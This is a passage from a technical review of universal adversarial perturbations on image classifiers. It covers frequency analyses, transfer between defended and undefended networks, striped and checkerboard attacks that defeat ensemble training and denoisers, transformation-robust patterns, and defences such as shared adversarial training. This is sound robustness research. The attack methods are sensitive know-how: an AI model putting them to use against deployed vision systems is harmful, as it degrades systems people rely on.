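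This explanation fits image-specific perturbations better than universal ones. A universal perturbation covers the whole image and is the same wherever the object is, so it can't follow the important regions of each photograph. The attack that Dong and colleagues built on this idea also averages the gradient over neighbouring positions, which smooths the perturbation, so the attack's success against defences fits the fine-and-coarse account equally well.

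### Frequency measurements

Frequency describes fine and coarse patterns more precisely. An image is made up of waves. The low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture, and the high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) find that universal patterns that fool a network on most images are strictly high-frequency. When they made the patterns smooth, the fooling ratio dropped sharply. When they removed the low frequencies, a pattern for VGG19 still reached 90.1%, compared with 94.4% without the filter.

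They also combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. With one choice of filter, VGG19 correctly labelled 16.07% of the low-frequency images and 23.13% of the high-frequency ones when tested on them separately. On the combined images, its label matched the low-frequency photograph in only 0.87% of cases and the high-frequency one in 15.95%. The fine detail almost completely overrode the coarse content, although accuracy on each alone was roughly comparable. This suggests that the pattern outweighs the image in the correlation analysis because undefended networks give so much weight to fine detail.

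All of these networks were undefended. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) examines a ResNet-20 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed on this network were mainly low-frequency, with some high-frequency content, and its first-layer filters were smoother than those of an ordinary network. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022) summarises earlier work with a similar finding, that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations but leaves them vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

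*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) reports the most informative experiment on ImageNet. They ran an image-specific attack that could change only some of an image's wave components. One version could change only the 128 × 128 lowest-frequency components out of 299 × 299, or about 18%. Others could change the same number of mid-frequency or randomly chosen components, to check whether any restriction would have the same effect. The main defended model they attacked was an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

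The low-frequency attack beat the other restricted versions throughout. It was roughly as successful against the ensemble-trained network as against an undefended one. It also transferred to defended models better than the unrestricted attack did, but it had no such advantage between undefended networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences appear robust only when the attacker uses high frequencies. They did not test a PGD-trained network on ImageNet, and the result did not hold on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

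### Hardened sources and hardened targets

If adversarially trained networks were harder to fool in every respect, they should also resist perturbations computed on other adversarially trained networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide data to check this in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including vision transformers, and obtained a normally trained version of each. For the transfer test, they computed image-specific perturbations at ε = 16 on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones, using both versions of each network. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

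| Source | Adversarially trained target | Undefended target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained networks resisted perturbations computed on undefended networks fairly well, but not those computed on defended networks with the same architectures and perturbation budget. A mismatch between the source and target networks explains this better than general robustness does.

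The training budget supports the same explanation. The developers trained with ε = 2, so ε = 16 is far beyond what these networks learned to resist. With full access, an attacker needed only ε = 5 to push all 36 networks below 13% accuracy. Perturbations from undefended networks were more than three times as large but did much less damage on average.

However, the mismatch affects only perturbations from undefended sources. Perturbations from hardened sources worked better on undefended targets than perturbations from undefended sources did. In Park and colleagues' scaling test, the pattern from the hardened network also fooled the undefended one. Undefended networks therefore seem to be sensitive to both fine and coarse patterns, and adversarial training removes much of the sensitivity to fine ones.

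Awad and colleagues suggest that different adversarially trained networks rely on object parts, so perturbations that disrupt those parts transfer between them. Their maps of influential pixels for a photograph of an ostrich highlight the head, body and legs in an adversarially trained DenseNet121, and feather texture and background in the ordinary version. These maps are only illustrations, so the evidence for the explanation is much weaker than the evidence for transfer, and the study includes no universal perturbations.

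### How much class information the patterns carry

Park and colleagues approach the question through the theory of non-robust features. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the allowed set S:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{v\in S}\,y\,f(x+v)\Big]>0$$

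A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features, while adversarial training penalises it. If universal perturbations work mainly by changing non-robust features, they should have little effect on an adversarially trained network.

Park and colleagues measured how much class information the perturbations carry by training networks on relabelled images, where only the added perturbation links an image to its label. The table shows these networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, for which guessing would give 10%.

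| Images and limit on the perturbation | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet subset, ε = 8 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations therefore carry some information that helps a network recognise real objects, but much less than image-specific perturbations do. A small part of this information could come from robust features that the perturbation shifts slightly. To limit that contribution, Park and colleagues assigned labels so that the robust features indicated the wrong class. Accuracy for universal perturbations at ε = 8 then fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, which is still above chance.

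In another check, they kept the features of existing networks fixed and trained only a final layer on the images with universal perturbations. Accuracy was 35.0% with features from an independently trained network of the original type, 26.4% with those from an undefended VGG16 and 22.3% with those from an adversarially trained network. Robust features gave the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But accuracy fell by 8.6 points with the switch to VGG16 and was only another 4.1 points lower with the adversarially trained network. Much of the information was therefore specific to the original architecture, and even an undefended network of a different type missed it.

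To test transfer, Park and colleagues computed both kinds of perturbation on a ResNet-18 and kept only the perturbed images that fooled it. They then counted how many of these images received the target label from another ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, and from a VGG16. Universal perturbations transferred less well for every class, which suggests that different networks share fewer of the features these perturbations exploit.

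This test is demanding because it counts only the target label, and a pattern can fail to produce that label on a new network while still causing errors on most images. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a "sea lion" pattern from ResNet152 changed 55.05% of labels on VGG16, but only 1.63% of images were labelled "sea lion".

Weak class information can't be the main reason universal perturbations fail on adversarially trained networks, because it doesn't stop them from transferring widely among undefended ones. Image-specific perturbations carry much more information, yet they also added less than 2 points of error on the PGD and feature-denoising networks at ε = 16. The part of the theory that could explain these failures is the claim that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which nearly restates the sensitivity account. Weak class information may still explain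 why universal perturbations did worse than image-specific ones on ensemble-trained networks at ε = 16.

### Why ensemble adversarial training protects less

Only the sensitivity account gives a specific reason why ensemble adversarial training protects less well. If the fixed networks that supply the training perturbations are undefended, those perturbations will be mostly fine-grained, so the new network learns to ignore fine patterns but trains little on coarse ones. In full adversarial training, as the network becomes less sensitive to fine patterns, the attack has to find coarser ones, and the network then trains on those too.

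This predicts that ensemble-trained networks should be especially weak against coarse patterns, as Sharma and colleagues found with image-specific perturbations. Li and colleagues extended the result to a universal pattern in a control experiment, where they changed each column of pixels by +16 or −16 at random, without using any network. These stripes raised the error of the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 by 14.0 points, compared with 3.76 for the generative attack at the same budget. Evidently a pattern can do damage here without learned features or class information, though a comparison with an undefended network would show how much of the damage is specific to the defence.

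The stripes also show that "low-frequency" is too simple a description. They are uniform along each column but can change abruptly between columns, so they contain high horizontal frequencies. Local uniformity in one direction may be enough.

The argument has two gaps. Universal perturbations from undefended networks are mostly fine-grained, so ensemble training should handle them well, yet the generative attack did more damage to ensemble-trained networks than to the PGD network. The argument can explain this only if the attack's patterns contain some coarse structure, which nobody appears to have measured. Training on fine patterns may also protect more broadly than the argument implies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), networks trained on perturbations from a single frequency band resisted attacks in that band, but training on middle and high frequencies also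 gave protection over a fairly wide range.

The other accounts can explain the weakness of ensemble training only after the fact, by supposing that it removes fewer dominant or non-robust features. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* describes a geometric explanation, in which universal perturbations lie in a small set of directions that cross the decision boundary near many different images. This explanation, too, can account for the weakness only after the fact. Adversarial training could plausibly change those directions, but this is conjecture without measurements on networks trained both ways.

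The network trained with adversarial logit pairing would be a useful test of the sensitivity account. Of the six adversarially trained networks in the nine-defence comparison, it lost the largest share of its accuracy to the generative attack at ε = 32, even though it was trained on its own perturbations. If the account is right, perturbations computed on this network should look fine-grained, as they do on an undefended one. If they are coarse, its weakness must have another cause.

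## What changes when the attack is designed with defences in mind?

Attacks designed with a defence in mind can be far more effective against ensemble-trained networks and input filters, even without access to the target. Full adversarial training resists these attacks better. The best-documented attack of this kind raised the error rate of the two strongest adversarially trained networks by about 2.4 percentage points at ε = 16, but by about 25 at ε = 32.

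An attacker without access to the target model can still choose a pattern shape that defended models are sensitive to, compute the pattern on their own defended model, or make it withstand changes to the input. Most of the evidence on universal patterns is about their shape.

### Turning a fine gradient into uniform regions

Li and colleagues noticed that perturbations computed on hardened networks have uniform regions. They built an attack that produces such regions in perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception-v3, reasoning that they should work against defended models. The attack doesn't use a defended model to compute the perturbations.

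The attack extends the simplest image-specific method, which adds ε·sign(g) to an image x, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Li and colleagues put a small network T, the gradient transformer module, between the gradient and the sign:

$$x_{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(T(g)\big)$$

They trained T on 5,000 photographs, repeating four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on the undefended network.
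2. Pass g through T and add the resulting perturbation to the image.
3. Run the perturbed image through the same undefended network and measure the loss.
4. Adjust the parameters of T to raise that loss, leaving the classifier as it is.

The module has the form

$$T(g)=\mathrm{RN}\big(\mathrm{conv}(g)\big)+g.$$

Here conv is a convolution that mixes the three colour channels and adds a constant to each. RN, the region norm, divides the image into regions and treats all the values in a region as one group. By default, each column of pixels is a region. For a value u in region k,

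$$\mathrm{RN}(u)=\gamma_k\,\frac{u-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k,$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the region's values, and training sets γ_k and β_k. All the pixels in a column share these four numbers, so the module can easily push a whole column up or down but has no separate control over single pixels. RN starts out returning zero, which means that T at first passes the gradient through unchanged. Training therefore begins with a perturbation that already does some damage.

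### Why underfitting produces one pattern

Li and colleagues' perturbation ends up the same for every image, though they never require this, because the module T is too simple to vary it. T has 12 + 2K parameters, where K is the number of regions. For an image 299 pixels wide, divided into one-pixel columns, T has 610 parameters, while an unconstrained pattern of that size has 268,203 separate values.

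T has too few parameters to learn a different response to each gradient when it is trained on 5,000 images, so it underfits and learns whatever raises the images' average loss. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the strength of the signals inside the module. After training on 5,000 or 45,000 images, the output of RN was mostly more than ten times as large as the original gradient, and the output of the convolution depended little on its input. When they trained on only four images, the convolution still responded to the gradient, and a fixed pattern did much worse than perturbations tailored to each image.

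Feeding the trained module zeros instead of a gradient produces a strictly universal pattern. The convolution then returns the same three constants at every pixel, so RN returns one value per colour for each column. Taking signs turns these values into +ε or −ε. The pattern is a set of coloured vertical stripes, and optimising it means choosing three signs for each column.

### Error increases on the nine defences

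The next table gives the results on eight of the nine defended targets from the 2019 comparison, with Inception-v3 as the source. The last two columns show the clean accuracy minus the error increase.

| Target | Error increase, ε = 16 | Error increase, ε = 32 | Accuracy left, ε = 16 | Accuracy left, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with three networks | 32.5 | 60.8 | 42.5% | 14.2% |
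| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with four networks | 31.6 | 58.7 | 43.9% | 16.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 24.6 | 57.0 | 54.1% | 21.7% |
| PGD | 2.40 | 25.8 | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 17.8 | 39.4 | 33.6% | 12.0% |
| Feature denoising | 2.38 | 24.5 | 62.5% | 40.4% |
| High-level denoiser | 26.8 | 57.5 | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 23.3 | 56.1 | 56.8% | 24.0% |

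On the ninth target, total variation minimisation, patterns from Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 each added 37.1 points at ε = 16. At ε = 32, they reduced its accuracy to about 5%.

The older universal attacks added at most 5.48 points on the ensemble-trained networks at ε = 16 and less than 2 on the denoiser. The striped pattern added 24.6 to 32.5 points on the ensemble-trained networks and 26.8 on the denoiser, more than any of the three image-specific attacks added on these targets. The denoiser's near-immunity to the older attacks therefore did not extend to all universal patterns.

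The striped pattern also changes the ranking of the defences. At ε = 16, the ensemble-trained networks were more accurate than the PGD and feature-denoising networks under the generative attack, but less accurate under the striped pattern. Ensemble training is therefore a good defence against weak transferred patterns only if the attacker doesn't know about the striped pattern.

At ε = 16, the change of shape made little difference against the PGD and feature-denoising networks. The best image-specific attack had added 1.90 and 1.62 points on them, so the new attack's lead is well under a point, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 5,000 test images. These networks evidently tolerate coarse patterns as well as fine ones at that strength, which fits the idea that full adversarial training eventually exposes a network to coarse perturbations too. Doubling the budget to ε = 32 increases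 the damage about tenfold, to roughly twice what the generative attack achieved at that budget.

Changing the source network makes little difference to these results. With Inception-v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, the pattern added 21.2 to 29.8 points on the ensemble-trained networks at ε = 16, but no more than 2.20 on the PGD and feature-denoising networks. At ε = 32, it added 28.3 to 32.2 points on those two, somewhat more than the pattern from Inception-v3.

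### How much of the effect comes from the shape

Li and colleagues compared four ways of setting the stripes. The target was the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and the regions were the same each time.

| How the attacker sets the stripes | Error increase |
|---|---|
| At random, +ε or −ε for each region | 14.0 |
| By optimising them directly on the undefended network | 19.4 |
| By training the module on random noise instead of gradients | 19.3 |
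| By the full method | 24.6 |

Random stripes account for 57% of the full effect. They also beat every image-specific attack in the main comparison at ε = 16. Making the stripes requires no network, no photographs and almost no computing power, whereas the image-specific attacks calculate a new perturbation for each image on an ordinary Inception-v3.

Optimising the stripes adds 5.4 points, and the full method adds 5.2 more. Li and colleagues attribute the last gain to a better starting point, since their module begins with real gradients. The gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images, but different random stripes could vary in strength, and a single result doesn't show by how much. We also can't extend the 57% to other defences. On the PGD network, the full method added only 2.40 points at this budget, so an ablation there would need ε = 32 to show a measurable difference.

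Horizontal stripes, diagonal stripes and a grid of squares were almost as effective as vertical stripes, and each did better than the strongest image-specific attack. The wrong labels depended on the pattern. With the grid, the most common were quilt, shower curtain and container ship, which all tend to have grid-like textures in photographs. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that the patterns disturb a network's low-level features, such as its responses to edges and texture.

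If so, the patterns should also disturb networks built for other tasks, since many of them have similar early layers. Li and colleagues computed a pattern on a network that outlines objects and tested it on one that draws boxes around them. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 69.2 to 31.6. The best image-specific attack lowered it to 36.2. The detector had no defence, so uniform regions harm undefended models too. Sensitivity to these regions is better described as a weakness that many networks share and that ensemble training doesn't remove.

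### Stripes found from labels alone

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also used stripes in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, though defences were not their main concern. They assumed an attacker who sees only the label a model returns, and chose stripes because the first layers of convolutional networks are known to respond strongly to them.

The search starts with an empty pattern and a few hundred images. At each step it picks a diagonal line of pixels in one colour channel, which wraps round at the edge. It tries both adding and subtracting a small amount along that line, and keeps whichever version changes more labels. A momentum term carries over part of the earlier changes so that successive steps don't cancel out, and the search rescales the pattern to a fixed Euclidean length. The result looks like diagonal stripes.

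Using 500 ImageNet photographs and queries to VGG16, Wu and colleagues fooled that network on 77.4% of the images it had labelled correctly. The 2017 method, which had full access to VGG16, fooled it on 57.8%. Both patterns typically changed each colour value by about 10. On ResNet50, which neither attack had used, the rates were 43.1% and 28.3%. The 2017 method was at a disadvantage in this comparison, since its reported fooling ratio on VGG16 was 78.3% with 10,000 images.

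The choice of queried network made little difference. Wu and colleagues made a pattern for each of five networks and tested all five patterns on every network. On ResNet50, success ranged only from 35.6% to 43.1%, and the pattern made for ResNet50 itself came second to the one made for VGG16. On GoogLeNet, the range was 32.3% to 38.9%. If the search had mainly exploited quirks of one model, each pattern should have done clearly best on its own network. The narrow ranges fit Li and colleagues' finding that much of the effect comes from the shape.

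Wu and colleagues also tested their attack on CIFAR-10 networks protected by smoothing, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation or training on universal perturbations. Accuracy fell to around 50% when the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 8, and to nearly 20% at a length of 16. Perturbations of those lengths are probably very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 8 spread over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image typically changes each number by about 37 on the 0 to 255 scale. The result shows that the defences fail when the perturbation is large enough, but it provides little evidence about fainter patterns.

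An attacker doesn't even need labels. Zhang, Benz and colleagues report in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* that simple repeating patterns, such as vertical or horizontal stripes and checkerboards, make a strong attack without any optimisation. They found these patterns more effective than an elaborate earlier method for attackers without access to the target model, and also effective against object detection and segmentation.

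Testing checkerboard perturbations with different square sizes on an ensemble-trained network would help to show whether uniform regions matter there or whether any regular repetition is enough. A board with large squares has uniform regions, while one with single-pixel squares has none and is as fine-grained as a pattern can be.

Searching without gradients isn't enough to make an attack suited to defended models. The evolutionary method in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* also needs no gradients, but it varies individual pixels and doesn't favour regions. After 64 generations, its pattern reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16. All three are ordinary networks, so "robust" in the title shouldn't be read as a claim about defended ones.

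### Computing the pattern on a defended network

An attacker could also generate perturbations using a defended network instead of guessing which shapes will work. Such perturbations are already coarser, and Awad and colleagues found that image-specific ones transfer well between adversarially trained networks.

Shafahi and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, again with image-specific perturbations, using copies of one architecture trained in different ways. In the table, "one-step" means adversarial training with a single gradient step, and "universal" means training against one shared pattern that changes along with the network. The figures are accuracies under attack, so a low number means the perturbations transferred well.

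| Target | Undefended source | One-step source | PGD source | Universal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 34.1% | 77.4% | 22.0% |
| One-step | 53.9% | – | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| PGD | 84.1% | 86.3% | – | 76.3% |
| Universal | 90.0% | 90.8% | 70.4% | – |

Perturbations made on the universally trained source network reduced the average accuracy of all the other networks, including a second one-step variant, to 35.4%. No other source brought the average below 56.8%. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that attackers can strengthen a transfer attack by first making their source network universally robust.

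The average covers large differences between targets. Most of the advantage comes from the undefended and one-step networks, which are easy to fool anyway. The PGD network labels 87.3% of clean images correctly and still labels 76.3% correctly against the best source. That is a loss of 11 points, compared with 3 from an undefended source.

The table also shows that a defended source isn't always a good one. Perturbations from the PGD network did little to the undefended network, which kept 77.4% accuracy, but they were the most effective against the universally trained network. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarially trained sources beat undefended ones even on undefended targets. Their attack budget was eight times the one used in training, which may explain the difference, because a perturbation that barely disturbs its own source has little effect to transfer to other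 networks.

This problem should be worse for universal patterns. A single pattern hardly affects a PGD-trained network even when the attacker computes it on that network, so an attacker working within the usual budget will get a weak signal to optimise. Park and colleagues avoided this by computing a much larger pattern and then scaling it down. This might also produce patterns that transfer to other hardened networks, but their experiment included only one. The tests by Shafahi and Awad and their colleagues used image-specific perturbations, so they don't settle the question either.

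### Combining several source networks

An attacker who doesn't know which defence to expect could combine defended and undefended source models, but research on undefended ensembles suggests that one model may dominate the resulting pattern. Weng, Luo and colleagues, in *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks*, computed patterns on VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 together by averaging the networks' raw scores. When they fed the finished pattern to the networks by itself, the averaged scores had a correlation of 1.00 with VGG16's scores, but only 0.76 with ResNet50's and 0.69 with DenseNet121's. In effect, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 had contributed little to the pattern.

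The obvious remedy is to penalise differences between each network's predictions and the average. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fails for a reason that becomes clear when it is split in two. Let p be the probability that the averaged scores give to the class the pattern favours. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{favoured class against the rest}}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{among the rest}}.$$

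As the attack succeeds, p approaches 1. At p = 0.999, the second term has a weight of only 0.001, so the penalty barely depends on how the networks rank the other 999 classes. Weng and colleagues therefore keep only the divergence among the other classes and give it full weight. They also adjust the networks' weights during the attack, giving more weight to those the pattern is failing to fool.

| Fooling ratio | Plain average | With both changes |
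|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (source) | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| ResNet50 (source) | 74.7% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet121 (source) | 68.4% | 86.3% |
| Average of eight other networks | 67.8% | 77.0% |

The attack gave up a few points on VGG16 and gained far more elsewhere, including 9 points on networks it had never used.

In a mixed ensemble, the undefended networks would probably dominate in the same way, but even more strongly. They are much easier to fool, so an attacker who maximises an average loss makes the fastest progress by focusing on them and neglecting the defended network. Varying the weights would shift the attack towards the defended network and presumably reduce success on the ordinary ones somewhat. Adding more undefended sources is no substitute, since Huang and colleagues' pattern with a limit on each colour value failed against adversarially fine-tuned encoders even with 64 sources.

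### Preparing for changes to the pattern

A pattern can also lose its effect because something alters it on the way to the classifier. A sticker on a lens may sit slightly askew, or the light may change its contrast. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes an attack that allows for this. Instead of maximising the loss for the pattern u alone, it maximises the average over a set of random transformations τ:

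$$\max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[L\big(f(x+\tau(u)),\,f(x)\big)\big]$$

A simple version draws a few transformations for each batch of images and takes one gradient step. The full method, RobustUAP, draws 738 and keeps taking steps on the same batch until a chosen share of the transformed patterns succeeds. The number comes from a standard bound. To estimate a share to within ψ, with a chance of error of at most φ, one needs

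$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\varphi}$$

samples, which gives 738 when both are 0.05. The bound formally covers random noise added to the pattern, and the paper claims no such guarantee for rotations and similar changes.

The next table shows results for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. A transformed copy of the pattern counts as a success if it changes more than 60% of labels. The standard pattern comes from the 2017 method.

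| Change to the pattern | Standard: copies that succeed | RobustUAP: copies that succeed | Standard: average labels changed | RobustUAP: average labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 97.1% | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| Slight scaling, rotation and brightness changes | 22.3% | 96.1% | 44.9% | 82.2% |
| Rotation of up to 20 degrees | 0.0% | 93.2% | 16.3% | 81.3% |
| Five kinds of change combined | 0.0% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 75.3% |

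The 60% threshold makes the standard pattern look less effective than it is. After a small shift, the pattern still changes more than half of all labels on average, although only about a third of the shifted copies reach the threshold. It fails by both measures when rotated. When nothing alters it, the robust pattern is only slightly less successful than the standard one, at 91.3% compared with 95.5%.

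Even the simple version of averaging over transformations provides most of the improvement. In the hardest case, it reached 63.1%, compared with 0.0% for the standard pattern and 86.4% for RobustUAP. RobustUAP takes nearly four times as long, and it reached 72.0% when limited to the same time as the simple version.

An attacker may not know which changes the pattern will undergo, so the paper also tests patterns trained on random mixtures of general changes to frequency content, position and colour. After JPEG compression, which was not part of the training, these patterns passed the 60% threshold in 73.3% of cases, compared with 37.3% for patterns trained on the five specific changes and 3.9% for patterns trained only on simulated fog.

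These figures don't show how well such patterns get past a filter, because the compression acts on the pattern alone, not on the perturbed image. The closest test applied the five combined changes to the whole perturbed image. The standard pattern then had a success rate of 75.6% and the robust one 91.7%, so the robust pattern's advantage shrank from 62 points to 16. Part of both rates is not due to the patterns, because rotating and rescaling a clean photograph also changes some labels. Designing for transformations seems to help a good deal when only the pattern is transformed, and much less when a defender transforms the whole perturbed image.

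Separate paths do occur in practice. The researchers attacked FIRE, a system that predicts the state of a radio channel for a mobile base station, by transmitting universal patterns over the air. The robust pattern lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted channel by a median of 4.06 decibels. A standard pattern lowered it by 1.91, hardly more than the 1.84 from random noise.

RobustUAP did poorly against dedicated defences on CIFAR-10. With the five changes combined, it altered an average of 7.6% of labels for a classifier behind the diffusion purifier DiffPure, and 2.6% and 3.1% for two leading entries in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The average on an undefended VGG16 was 76.4%. The paper doesn't specify which network the researchers used to compute the patterns for the defended models, so the low numbers could reflect poor transfer, strong defences or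 both. It reports 0.0% for the standard pattern on all three defended models. This is surprising for DiffPure, because a purifier that adds random noise would normally change a few labels even without an attack.

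## How well do defended networks resist perturbations trained on them?

Some adversarially trained networks lose only one or two points of accuracy to universal perturbations computed on the networks themselves, as long as the perturbations stay within the size limit used in training. Retraining on a fixed set of perturbations protects much less. To test such a defence, researchers have to compute new perturbations on the finished network, since those made for the old weights may fail simply because the weights have changed. Even strong results against new perturbations don't guarantee robustness, and the accuracy that researchers can currently guarantee is far lower than what they measure.

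### Retraining on stored perturbations

The simplest defence is to compute some universal perturbations, add them to training images and train the network further with the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed this in their 2017 paper. But an attacker can repeat the attack on the retrained network and find a perturbation that was not used in training.

Mummadi and colleagues reran the defence on CIFAR-10. In each of five successive rounds, they computed ten patterns with the 2017 method, trained the network for five passes over the data with a randomly chosen pattern each time, and then attacked it. They also ran 45 passes of a 2018 extension by Pérolat and colleagues, which computes one new pattern at the start of every pass and draws from all the patterns collected so far.

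Under a fresh stochastic gradient attack, ordinary adversarial training gave more robustness than either defence at the same accuracy on clean images. It was also faster, taking 189 seconds per pass, compared with 3,118 for the 2017 defence and 3,840 for the extension. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the networks overfit to the stored patterns, which stay fixed while the weights change.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found a similar result in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, where they retrained six networks on ten stored patterns each. The defender had the unrealistic advantage of knowing which class the attacker wanted. Universal perturbations still produced that class for 22.3% of images on average, and accuracy under attack was 47.6%. The retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

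### Why ordinary adversarial training should help

Adversarial training usually mixes clean and perturbed images. In the notation for the three risks, the developer minimises

$$\sigma\,\rho_{adv}(\theta,S)+(1-\sigma)\,\rho_{exp}(\theta),$$

where σ sets the weight on robustness. Since universal risk cannot exceed adversarial risk, training with σ = 1 pushes down an upper bound on universal risk. Ordinary training, with σ = 0, only pushes down a lower bound, which explains why it gives so little protection.

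The argument assumes that the developer finds nearly the worst perturbation for each image. In practice the developer takes a few gradient steps and may miss it, in which case the training loss underestimates adversarial risk and no longer gives an upper bound. Shafahi and colleagues computed universal perturbations at ε = 8 directly on CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture. An undefended network fell from 95.2% accuracy to 9.2%. A network trained against a single gradient step per image fell from 91.4% to 51.0%, while one trained against seven steps fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%.

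The seven-step network is therefore almost immune at this budget, but its clean accuracy is eight points lower. Part of that loss comes from making the network resist image-specific perturbations, which a developer worried only about universal ones doesn't need.

### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues reduce the price by making several images share a perturbation during training. On CIFAR-10, the procedure for each batch of 128 images is as follows:

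1. Split the batch into groups of s images.
2. Start each group with a random pattern within the budget and compute the gradient of the loss for every image.
3. Average the gradients within each group, take the sign, move the group's pattern by half the budget and clip it. Do this four times.
4. Add each pattern to all the images in its group and update the network.

When the group size s is 1, the method is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups take no longer, because the method still computes one gradient per image at each step. The loss has a low cap, so pushing the correct label's probability below 0.2 does not increase it.

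The corresponding risk averages over groups instead of single images:

$$\rho_s=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{v\in S}\ \frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}L(\theta,x_i+v,y_i)\Big]$$

For a batch of d images, with d and the group sizes powers of two,

$$\rho_{uni}\le\rho_d\le\dots\le\rho_4\le\rho_2\le\rho_1=\rho_{adv}.$$

Larger groups give a tighter upper bound on universal risk, provided the attack finds nearly the best pattern for each group. If a group of four is split into two pairs, both pairs could reuse the group's best pattern and the average loss would stay the same, so finding the best pattern for each pair can't lower the loss and may raise it. Suppose, for example, that a different pattern fools each of four images, and no pattern fools more than one. The risk is 1 when each image has its own pattern, one half when each pair shares one, and one quarter when all four share one.

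### The smallest budget that causes 75% error

To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest size limit ε at which one universal perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images. They began with a search range of 0 to 255 and halved it ten times, running a new stochastic gradient attack on the trained network at each ε they tried. On CIFAR-10, each attack took 200 steps with batches of 16 drawn from 5,000 validation images, and they tested the resulting perturbation on 512 other images.

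The table compares CIFAR-10 networks with about 90% clean accuracy.

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Smallest ε found for 75% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| Adversarial, s = 1 | 4 | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| Shared, s = 8 | 8 | 90.1% | 36.6 |
| Shared, s = 64 | 14 | 89.9% | 44.1 |

Groups of 64 nearly tripled the required budget but lowered accuracy by just over three points. With a weaker setting, they raised the required budget to 22.7 without lowering accuracy. But ordinary adversarial training provides most of the improvement, and groups of 8 add nothing to it.

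Large groups have an advantage because sharing makes each training perturbation weaker, so the developer can use a larger training budget before accuracy falls. At the same settings as the last row, a budget of 14 and σ = 0.7, ordinary adversarial training produced a more robust network, with a threshold of 54.0, but its clean accuracy was only 78.8%.

These thresholds are upper bounds on robustness. An attack that succeeds at ε = 44.1 shows that a damaging pattern exists at that budget, but a better attack might find one at 30. The thresholds are also somewhat noisy. Changing only σ in the last row moved the threshold to between 37.6 and 43.3, so choosing the highest value from a grid of settings probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. A budget of 44 is a sixth of the colour scale, so the pattern is plainly visible. For the largest training budgets, the pattern needed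 to fool the network hid the cat in an example picture so well that a person couldn't have recognised it either.

On 200 ImageNet classes, an ordinary wide residual network had 77.6% accuracy and a threshold of 8.4. Shared training with groups of 32 raised the threshold to 15.0 with negligible loss of accuracy, or to 25.6 with accuracy reduced to 72.7%. The attack used batches of 10,000 images but only 20 steps, and Mummadi and colleagues tested it on 10,000 validation images.

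The gain over ordinary adversarial training is less certain. At 71.8% accuracy, a network with ordinary adversarial training had a threshold of 23.9, less than two units below the network with shared adversarial training. That difference is weak evidence, because in the same experiment raising the training budget from 6 to 10 lowered the threshold of ordinary adversarial training from 23.9 to 13.9, when it should have raised it. The threefold improvement over the undefended network is much more certain, though 20 steps may be too few to find the strongest pattern on a hardened network.

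### When the two kinds of robustness part ways

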